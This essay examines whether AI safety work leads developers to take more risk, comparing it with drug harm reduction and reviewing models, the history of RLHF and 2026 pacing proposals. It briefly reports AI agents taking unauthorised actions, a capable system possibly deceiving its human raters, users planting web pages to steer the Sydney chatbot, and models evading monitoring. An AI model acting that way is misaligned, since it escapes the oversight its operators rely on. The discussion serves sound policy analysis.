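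He acknowledges that a sudden switch from complete compensation to none is unrealistic. Close to the ceiling, a little more safety would probably still lead to a little more risk. The model is more useful for identifying when safety work tends to backfire. This tends to happen if the developer would rather go without the system than have a catastrophe, and if safety fears are keeping the system's capability far below the ceiling.

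Trammell thinks the first condition usually holds and the second often does not. This is one reason he expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. The other is the delay, since people are safer until the developer responds. He adds that safety measures have usually helped when researchers have measured the results. But the delay also makes compensation easy to miss, because a study that ends too early will measure the benefit but not the response.

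### Heroin and alcohol

Trammell applies the same reasoning to heroin. Far fewer people use heroin than alcohol, although heroin is apparently more enjoyable, and he attributes this to its danger. Heroin currently kills fewer people than alcohol, but he thinks that if it became exactly as safe, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does today. He therefore would not be surprised if even a small improvement in heroin's current safety led to more than full compensation, with increased use raising total deaths.

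The first part of this is plausible. He admits that heroin is also illegal and socially discouraged, but argues that this too is largely because it is dangerous. If it were as safe as alcohol, the law and social attitudes might well relax, and millions of people might try it.

The inference about small improvements is much weaker, and naloxone is a good test of it. Naloxone leaves heroin far more dangerous than alcohol. It does nothing about addiction, infection or arrest, so someone who avoids heroin for fear of addiction has no more reason to try it when a friend carries naloxone. The studies of people who received naloxone found no large increase in their drug use. Deaths could fall with each modest improvement in safety and begin to rise only when heroin became safe enough to attract people who now drink.

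The comparison also combines two groups of people. Some people avoid heroin because it is dangerous, and a much safer drug would remove their reason for restraint. Others already inject it despite the danger. Harm reduction mainly serves the second group, so the important question for AI is which group developers resemble.

### A developer with no restraint to relax

The main reply to Trammell came from a commenter on his post, who argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", in which developers hold back a lot because of safety. The commenter did not think developers were doing this, and thought they might never do it, instead going at full speed until they either succeeded or caused a catastrophe. In that case, nothing would offset the benefits of safety work.

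*Ten people on the inside* describes a rushed and unreasonable AI developer where ten employees work on safety. An easily implemented safeguard would not lead this developer to take more risks, because fear is not holding it back. Safety work is therefore least likely to backfire at the most reckless company. It is more likely to backfire if the ten employees' methods reach a careful competitor that has been delaying a system because of the risk.

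Trammell largely agreed about the present. In 2024, he thought the leading systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear was not holding developers far below the ceiling, but he saw a good chance that this would change. If developers could build a system that offered enormous benefits but might kill everyone, a developer that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to wait. Safety work could then lead it to go ahead.

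The commenter accepted that this could happen, but said that developers in such a world would disagree about how large the risk was, and the one that thought it smallest would go first. Much technical safety research helps people agree about the danger, so it could keep the least worried developer from going first, as well as making systems safer. Trammell welcomed this possibility. His model assumes that safety work only makes a system safer, but research that reveals a danger can also make a developer more cautious.

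Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, also by Shlegeris, instead describes a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, a limit Shlegeris calls the safety budget. If the budget is fixed, better technology provides more safety for the same sacrifice, and the developer does not compensate by taking more risk. A developer with a fixed level of acceptable risk would compensate, like the drivers in Wilde's theory, by turning every improvement into more capability.

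Shlegeris warns that the budget model fails when a company adopts safeguards to satisfy others, such as regulators or its own staff. The company will choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. A better technique might make no difference if nobody has asked for it. He still thinks a few people using cheap techniques inside companies could reduce risk substantially, but he has become less keen on that approach and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

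### What competition adds

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals. A developer in a race gains more from extra capability, because being more capable also improves its chance of winning. It therefore has a stronger reason than one without rivals to respond to a safety improvement by moving faster.

Robert Trager and colleagues studied this question with the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. The model starts with a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. To improve performance, the company must accept more risk. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so that a system with any given level of performance is safer than before.

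A safety breakthrough that every company used would make them all safer if they kept their performance the same. But each company could instead improve performance at the old level of risk, and each knows that its rivals could do the same. A company that doesn't may lose the race. The companies can therefore end up with more powerful systems that are as dangerous as the old ones, even though they all use the breakthrough.

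The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at the boundary, in which case safety improvements reduce the risk unless they also help researchers push the boundary outwards. Companies that are somewhat careful operate below the boundary, and small safety improvements may only encourage them to take more risk. Total safety starts to rise once safety is cheap enough for these companies to reach the boundary. This agrees with the commenter's reply to Trammell and with the shape of his valley.

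The two accounts disagree about how likely safety work is to increase total risk. Trammell thinks we should sometimes expect it to. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it happens in the tradeoff model only if a particular formula determines who wins the race and the safety improvement works at every level of performance. Trammell's example also assumes that the improvement works at every level, since S protects a very capable system by the same rule as a modest one. If a technique stops working on more capable systems, a developer gains little by relying on it to build one.

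*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of competition. In its model, three companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists, and each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each company considers only its own loss. Gan sets up the model so that each company spends 50% on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

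If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. In the model, however, they raise their spending on capability research to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain from this and larger improvements, so compensation is partial even with strong competition. The inputs are assumptions rather than measurements, so the result is evidence that partial compensation is consistent with a race, but it does not estimate what real companies would do.

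Less productive safety research also makes Gan's companies race faster. When its productivity falls by a quarter, they spend 95% of their computing power on capability research, the most the model allows. Waiting is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn something useful in the meantime. As safety research improves, each month of waiting removes a larger share of the remaining danger, which is a reason to slow down, but there is also less danger left to remove, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's example, companies slow down when poor safety research improves, but speed up when it improves further.

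Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster safety progress gives AI companies more reason to be cautious. In their model, two companies are safe as long as neither's systems get ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady speed. If either company's systems get ahead, there is a constant risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Each company can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research. The faster that research moves, the less growth a company gives up by keeping pace with it.

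The result depends on two thresholds. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In the simplest version, where the risk is the same however far ahead the companies get, keeping pace cannot last if the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing cannot last if the risk is above (1 − g)α. If the risk is between these thresholds, either can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

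With α = 2, β = 1 and a disaster rate of 0.4, the outcome depends on how fast safety research moves. At half of top speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, both above the disaster rate, so the companies race. At 70% of top speed, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6, and the disaster rate falls between them, so the companies may race or keep pace. At 90%, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, both below the disaster rate, and racing no longer lasts. But if the risk instead grows as the companies get further ahead, even safety research close to top speed may not rule out a race.

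Developers respond differently to safety work in these models because the work does different things. In Trammell's model, it makes a more capable system less dangerous, which gives a developer more reason to build one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it raises the level of capability that is completely safe, which gives a developer more reason to stay below that level. A technique that makes more capable systems less dangerous may not raise the level that is completely safe.

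Lower risk can also weaken the case for stopping together. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that can never restart development once they stop. Each company wants to stop if its rival does when the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, but wants to continue whatever its rival does when the danger is low. Safety work that reduces the danger therefore moves the stopping point towards more capable systems. This would matter most if developers are willing to stop together, and in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested they might be.

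A developer's response also depends on its position in the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that a company with an overwhelming lead can afford to spend more on safety, but that a modest lead may not help, because rivals may cut corners to catch up. Similarly, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. It is therefore hard to persuade a developer that is behind to adopt a safeguard that would slow it down.

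### Safety work that is hard to offset

Trammell suggests choosing safety work that developers will find hard to offset. In the earlier example, k = 1 and S = 2, and the developer is about to release a system with C = 1, which gives a 61% chance of survival. Doubling S to 4 would raise that to 78% if the developer released the same system, but the developer moves up to C = 3 instead, and the chance falls to 47%. The kind of safety work Trammell suggests would leave C at 1.

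One way to benefit from better safety technology is to look for areas where developers will take a long time to respond to it. If they respond by building a more capable system, and that takes three years, the chance of survival stays higher until then. The gain is temporary, but people could use the time to develop other safeguards or agree on rules. A company that can release a new system every few months would leave much less time than drivers, who get used to safer cars slowly.

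Another approach is to make systems safer that developers are going to release anyway, without making it much safer to release the ones they are holding back. Suppose a technique doubles S for systems up to C = 1 and does nothing beyond that. Staying at C = 1 now gives the developer an expected payoff of about 1.6, while moving to C = 3 would give it only 0.9. So it stays, and the chance of survival is 78%. But a company may already be working on the safety of its next release, and outside help may then only replace work it would have done itself. Trammell notes that this is less likely with research on more distant systems.

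He also prefers safety work whose benefits developers underestimate, because they respond to how safe they think a system is. Correcting exaggerated claims is more practical than keeping the work secret, since a company cannot use a technique it does not know about. A commenter proposed telling people whenever a safeguard does much less than they believe, because their false confidence could do more harm than the safeguard does good. Tests that reveal dangerous abilities can also help by giving a developer a reason to hold back.

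The most dependable option is to combine safety work with a cap on capability. If a rule held C at 1 while S rose to 4, the chance of survival would again be 78%, even if the developer wanted to go further. A cap on every company would also prevent rivals from using the same technique to get ahead. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario cannot impose such a cap, but they can work on the systems their company already uses, where a safeguard is less likely to lead anyone to build something more dangerous.

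## Has AI safety work made developers take more risk?

Nobody knows, because no study measures AI developers' risk-taking the way drug studies measure injecting. The indirect evidence suggests at least one safety technique sped up AI development, but it seems to have done so mainly by making AI more useful. There is little sign that it made developers less afraid of a catastrophe.

The main studies of needle exchanges compared hundreds of people or counties. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so comparing them would prove little even if researchers could assign safety techniques at random. The companies also copy one another's successful techniques, which leaves no control group. Safety techniques also take a long time to reach products. The one with the best-known history took about five years to go from its first experiments to a popular product.

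Drug researchers can count overdoses, but there has been no AI catastrophe, so researchers studying AI would have to measure developers' restraint instead. Restraint is hard to see from outside because companies rarely announce the systems they decided not to build. To show risk compensation, researchers would need to know what a developer would have released without the safety work.

### Training from human feedback

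The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that score well. Paul Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, as he recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He did not think the simple version would be enough for very capable systems, since people cannot always tell whether an answer is good. He wanted a working version so researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human ratings were too expensive for the idea to be practical.

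An early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand. A larger team had the method working by 2019, and others at OpenAI then began using it in products. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was trained this way and became the most successful AI product up to that time.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, blamed the technique for much of what followed. In an exchange with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. No other company focused on capabilities had built its own version of the technique, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

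Christiano replied that training models with human feedback was only modestly better than the main alternative, training them on examples of good answers. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chatbot anyone could easily try, released when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that people would have noticed soon anyway, and that another team would have developed the technique if his had not.

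The two were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward human-level AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer, because more of the new money would go directly into building such systems. He attributed at least half of that to human feedback, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models had saved developers a few days.

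Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon offered a rough test of the alternatives to human feedback. It was hostile to users, and Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method. If so, the alternatives were much worse than Christiano thought. But Habryka was relying on another writer's guess about the training. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to influence its answers, so it was harder to control than ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to its training.

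Christiano also argued that a faster start did less harm than it seemed. If people underestimate AI for longer, he reasoned, they invest less at first and then catch up abruptly. He preferred dangerous systems to arrive when training one already cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a developer spending $1 billion could still scale up very quickly. He also expected most useful safety research to happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems to work with. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of delay.

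Both men made their estimates within months of ChatGPT's release, before most of the investment boom that followed. The case is still good evidence that safety work can speed up AI, but it is weaker evidence of risk compensation. A company can adopt a technique because customers like the result, without feeling any safer.

Developers may have taken somewhat more risk because safety work reduced one of the lesser dangers. Companies had been reluctant to release chatbots that might say something offensive, and training with human feedback made this less likely. It did much less to reduce the danger that a highly capable system would deceive the people rating it. PrEP similarly protects people from HIV but not from syphilis. If a company releases more because it is less worried about embarrassment, any danger that human feedback does not address can grow.

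### Solving the problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) turned this worry into a general argument. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem. If safety researchers solve it, the release comes sooner, which leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders haven't noticed.

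Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has solved the one problem its leaders worry about, which will take six years. Other researchers need four years to solve a second problem that the leaders know nothing about. At this pace, they will have solved both problems before the release. But if extra researchers help solve the first problem in two years, the company will release the system with the second problem only half solved.

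Wei Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even be harmful. He considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He accepts the odd consequence that work on a hidden problem can become harmful once leaders notice the problem, if others remain hidden.

His examples of legible problems include a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons or expresses a desire to wipe out humanity. He left examples of hidden problems out of the post because most readers would not recognise them as real, but he listed some in a later post.

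One reply, which Wei Dai attributes to Christiano's way of thinking, is that researchers may have to solve the visible problems first. They can hardly learn to supervise a system that outperforms them if they cannot yet get an ordinary chatbot to follow instructions. In the example, the four years of work on the second problem might have to wait until the first project was finished. Extra help with the first project would then do no harm, because it would bring forward the release and the solution to the second problem by the same amount.

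Other commenters doubted that visible problems stop anyone. One cited Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third pointed out that software companies have rushed releases ever since they could fix mistakes by updating a server.

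Wei Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problem that would delay a release. This keeps his reasoning intact but limits the work it applies to. If leaders will wait for solutions to only a few problems, most safety work does not bring the release forward, and the argument gives no reason to avoid it.

Events in 2026 gave his premise some support. OpenAI paused work in August after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic paused some training and testing after finding its AI agents taking unauthorised actions (International Business Times, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to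 improve safety*, 2026).

So at least some developers are exercising restraint that they could relax. The November pause is close to the situation Wei Dai describes, because better safety measures would presumably let Anthropic resume releases sooner. Whether resuming sooner would be dangerous depends on what else is wrong with the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Developers would not see a hidden problem, so it would not prompt them to hold the model back.

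Anthropic has considered a separate policy to limit the pace of its research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough without one. Such a policy could leave time to look for hidden problems, but only if it did not let the company speed up whenever it solved a visible one.

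### When only cautious developers adopt safeguards

Safety work could also increase total risk without making any developer less careful. According to a 2026 argument, cautious developers adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead, which makes the leading developer more likely to be reckless.

For example, suppose that two companies are equally likely to build a very powerful system first. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious company wins and 40% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 25%. A new safeguard halves the chance of catastrophe if the cautious company wins, to 5%, but slows the company down and cuts its chance of winning to 35%. The overall risk then rises to about 28%. If the safeguard slows the company only slightly, leaving it a 48% chance of winning, the overall risk falls to about 23%. The safeguard lowers the overall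 risk as long as the cautious company's chance of winning stays above about 43%.

The argument depends on four premises. The first, that a reckless developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe, is hard to dispute. The others are that caution slows a company down, that a company with a lead will extend it, and that cautious companies are the main ones to adopt new safeguards.

Caution probably costs AI developers money. Safety tests use computing power, and a company may have to retrain a model that fails them. Caution can also lose a company customers. After Anthropic had a dispute with the US Defense Department, the government named it a supply-chain risk, which prevented federal contractors from using its products.

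Anthropic has not fallen behind, however. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes the company as the industry's self-appointed safety leader. Yet in a comparison that the Chinese developer Moonshot published in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on a test of coding agents, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). One result cannot rule out that Anthropic would have been further ahead without its caution, but any slowdown has been small enough for the company to keep up.

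A company's lead may well grow, because investors prefer the leader and its AI systems can help build their successors. But Redwood Research points out that advances spread between companies through products, new hires, parties and hacking, which helps those behind catch up. Shlegeris also expects a reasonable developer to spend more on safety when it is further ahead. If so, a cautious company that fell behind would have less to spend on safety and less chance of winning, which makes the argument somewhat stronger.

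Whether the premise about who adopts safeguards holds depends on what a developer gives up by using them. Human feedback spread widely because it made products better, so even a reckless company had a reason to use it. Companies are less consistent about safeguards against misuse. When British and American government researchers tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But Moonshot then weakened the hacking ability of its next model, even though China's restrictions on exporting hacking technology were only a proposal.

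The argument is therefore most convincing for safeguards that are expensive and do nothing for customers. Its supporters recommend regulation that would require reckless companies to use the same safeguards. The argument is a much weaker objection to the cheap measures that the ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario could install, because those would barely slow the company that used them.

### Moonshot's hacking data

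Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made it by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after its initial training on text. The model became steadily better at breaking into software as this training increased, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company attributed the improvement to security material in both its general training data and its practice tasks.

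The company removed that material and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently discovered flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model was given the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
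| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the safeguard, the score would have risen by 57 points. The safeguard reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Anyone who saw only the scores of the two released models might conclude that Moonshot had adopted a safety measure and then taken far more risk.

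That conclusion would mistake a weak safeguard for risk compensation. The extra post-training also improved the model's coding and financial research, and Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to do it even without a safeguard. If Moonshot would have released the same model anyway, the removal reduced the danger, and no added risk-taking offset that reduction.

Compensation could have occurred if Moonshot would have withheld the version without the safeguard, because the safeguard then allowed the public to download a model that solves 81% of the tasks. When it announced the model, Moonshot said that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The version without the safeguard beat DeepSeek's open model, and the released version did not. Moonshot could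 say whether it would have withheld the more dangerous version, but we can't tell from the scores.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to do so regardless of what its rivals did. This is a clear case of a developer loosening a formal restraint, which none of Moonshot's scores can show.

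Dropping the promise would be risk compensation if Anthropic did it because better safety technology made the promise seem unnecessary. But competition explains the decision at least as well, because a company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop alone, even if its own safeguards have not improved.

The timing doesn't support the case for compensation either. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal Anthropic set on 19 February, to become as good at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company reached the goal in October, so it gave up the promise while this improvement was still a plan. It might have been counting on future progress, but one could say the same of almost any technology company.

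After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused some of its training and testing later in the same year, and then the general release of new models. Dropping the promise left the company free to choose when to pause. That is a real loss for anyone who was relying on the promise, but it isn't evidence of whether the company went on to take more risk.

### Asking for larger sacrifices

In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris favours pressing companies to make larger sacrifices, including, at the extreme, not training or releasing a model whose risks they cannot control.

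His reason is that he worries that looking at the problem from a company's point of view made him think too much about what people can do with little influence, and too little about how to make major changes in how companies handle dangerous systems. He says it also helped him avoid impractical suggestions. This reason is separate from risk compensation.

Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of company. A rushed but reasonable company shares its safety researchers' concerns and would do more if it had the resources, so it needs safeguards that take fewer of them. The other kind cares less about the danger and has to be pressured into acting. Its employees may have some power to do this, since they can threaten to quit. They also understand the company well enough to choose useful demands and check whether it has kept its word.

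Outsiders have a harder task, because a company that only wants to satisfy them may offer safety theatre. Shlegeris is also doubtful about a law that would just cap the risk of an AI takeover. He expects companies to run a risk of around 10% or 20% a year, which he thinks would seem insane to regulators. A government that believed that figure would do something much more drastic than set a limit, so he expects that companies that passed an official test would usually pass because the test was inaccurate.

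He therefore suggests judging some proposals by how hard it would be to get a company to agree to them, as well as by how much safety they offer for their cost. Evidence of danger could help persuade a company that shares its critics' values but doubts their predictions. But he expects the evidence to be confusing enough for developers to dismiss some of it.

A larger sacrifice can also be harder to offset than a better safeguard, because a company that agrees not to train a particular model gives up that model's capabilities. The company could still use the saved computing power to train a different model, so the agreement would have to cover that one too.

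## Is AI development as hard to stop as drug use?

AI development is probably easier to stop than drug use, at least for the next few years. Illegal drugs have millions of users and many sellers, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, using chips that very few factories can make. But a government that stopped its own companies would still have to worry about rivals abroad, and building a dangerous system takes less computing power each year.

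The case for harm reduction is strongest when the activity will continue whatever anyone does, or when stopping it would require giving up too much. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario can assume that development will continue because they have no power to stop their company, but a government can't assume this as easily.

### Why prohibition often fails

Many people use drugs, and they buy small amounts in private. Many are dependent, so they keep buying when the price goes up, though they may buy less. If the police arrest a dealer, somebody else can make money by supplying the same customers. Prohibition can also favour stronger drugs, because smugglers want to fit as many doses as possible into a small package, and fentanyl suits this much better than heroin.

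*The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that routine seizures have little or no effect on heroin's price or use. Sharp reductions in supply have been rare, so researchers have had few chances to study their effects, but one occurred in Australia in 2001.

### Australia's heroin shortage

In January 2001 heroin suddenly became scarce across Australia. Its price rose and its purity fell. Among people aged 15 to 54, opioid overdose deaths fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed at about that level for the next three years. Part of the fall may have come before the shortage, since the comparison starts in 1999, but the overall fall was still far larger than the 9–10% reduction that Rees and colleagues attributed to American naloxone laws. Reported hepatitis C infections also fell, although researchers had predicted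 a rise.

Many users turned to other drugs, mainly cocaine in New South Wales and amphetamines and benzodiazepines in Victoria. Some injected in riskier ways. *Was an increase in cocaine use among injecting drug users* estimates that police incidents for cocaine possession or use in New South Wales roughly tripled by March 2001 but returned to their earlier level after about six months. Stimulant deaths later rose slightly, by far less than opioid deaths had fallen. Degenhardt and colleagues were less sure about other harms from stimulants, which health records capture poorly.

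Police work probably helped cause the shortage. In 2000 Australian authorities seized more than 1,000 kilograms of heroin, about 30% of what the country used in a year. Earlier studies had put the share taken by routine seizures at 10%. The authorities also arrested key people in the few networks that controlled large imports, which probably made Australia less attractive to big traffickers. Changes in heroin-producing countries may have contributed, but Australia ran short at least a year before other countries that bought from the same regions.

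Some researchers argued that heroin had been unusually plentiful in the late 1990s and that the market was returning to normal. Degenhardt and colleagues replied with a statistical analysis of 17 sets of records, in which the shortage explained 47% of the variation over time and the earlier glut 8%. They also concluded that the two events were independent because the two statistical components were uncorrelated, but the method always produces uncorrelated components. Both sides accept that supply fell sharply and disagree only about what level of supply was normal.

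Other countries might find Australia's heroin shortage hard to repeat. Australia is an island with a fairly small heroin market, and a few centralised networks were importing the drug in bulk. After the arrests, smugglers went back to sending smaller amounts with couriers. Degenhardt and colleagues also reject the idea that the shortage proved harm reduction inferior. Australia already had widespread needle programmes and treatment, which probably limited the damage when users switched drugs.

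### A few companies and scarce chips

The supply of advanced AI looks more like those centralised heroin networks than like an ordinary drug market. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers computing power the most promising point of control. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC needs. The data centres that run the chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

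Societies have also held back valuable technologies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists human cloning, nuclear energy and early experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists suspended until they had agreed on rules. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies offered such quick commercial and military rewards. Nuclear weapons did offer a military advantage, and several countries built them.

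On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). So a government can act against a developer within its borders without waiting for a new law. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and a company can keep training new models while its old ones are off the market. The government also could not have done the same to an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded a model can keep running it.

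Some of the people building AI want to slow down. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help create a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at top speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). These developers are a little like drug users who want to quit, except that they keep going because they fear losing to a rival.

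### Agreeing on a limit

Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI, so the proposal would pace development rather than end it.

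One measure they suggest is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so the rule would forbid developers to train a model with a perplexity below some number. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

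Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity, which describes a model after pretraining, its initial training on text, and leaves out any gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored only 137 on the same measure, so the less capable model would have reached a perplexity limit first, according to a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

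Kaplan also expects developers to respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned systems, much as Australian heroin users switched to cocaine. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models of a given perplexity have gained capability about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less than that because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

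Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly without being much less dangerous. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to slow development. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

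A limit also needs someone to enforce it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether a company was keeping its promises. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits next, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and then to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Government rules would address that objection better than a voluntary agreement, which companies can abandon, as Anthropic did with its earlier promise to pause.

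### Why a halt would be hard to sustain

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites. If the leading developers stopped, a rogue developer with a tenth of their computing power would need to become ten times as efficient to catch up, which would take a little over three halvings, or about 27 months. With a hundredth of their computing power, it would need about four and a half years. The plausible range for the estimate is 5 to 14 months per halving, so the developer with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

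A pause might slow this progress, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. But AI systems that do research could speed it up. Research on algorithms is also much harder to police than data centres, since a government can hide a small research team more easily than a building full of chips. Carlsmith thinks the monitoring needed to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening. He still expects that a large group of countries could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling chips.

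The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading companies' models. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier. Stopping the leading companies would not remove the models that other people already have, and it would give slower developers time to catch up. It could still delay systems more capable than any that exist today, provided the slower developers also had to stop before building them.

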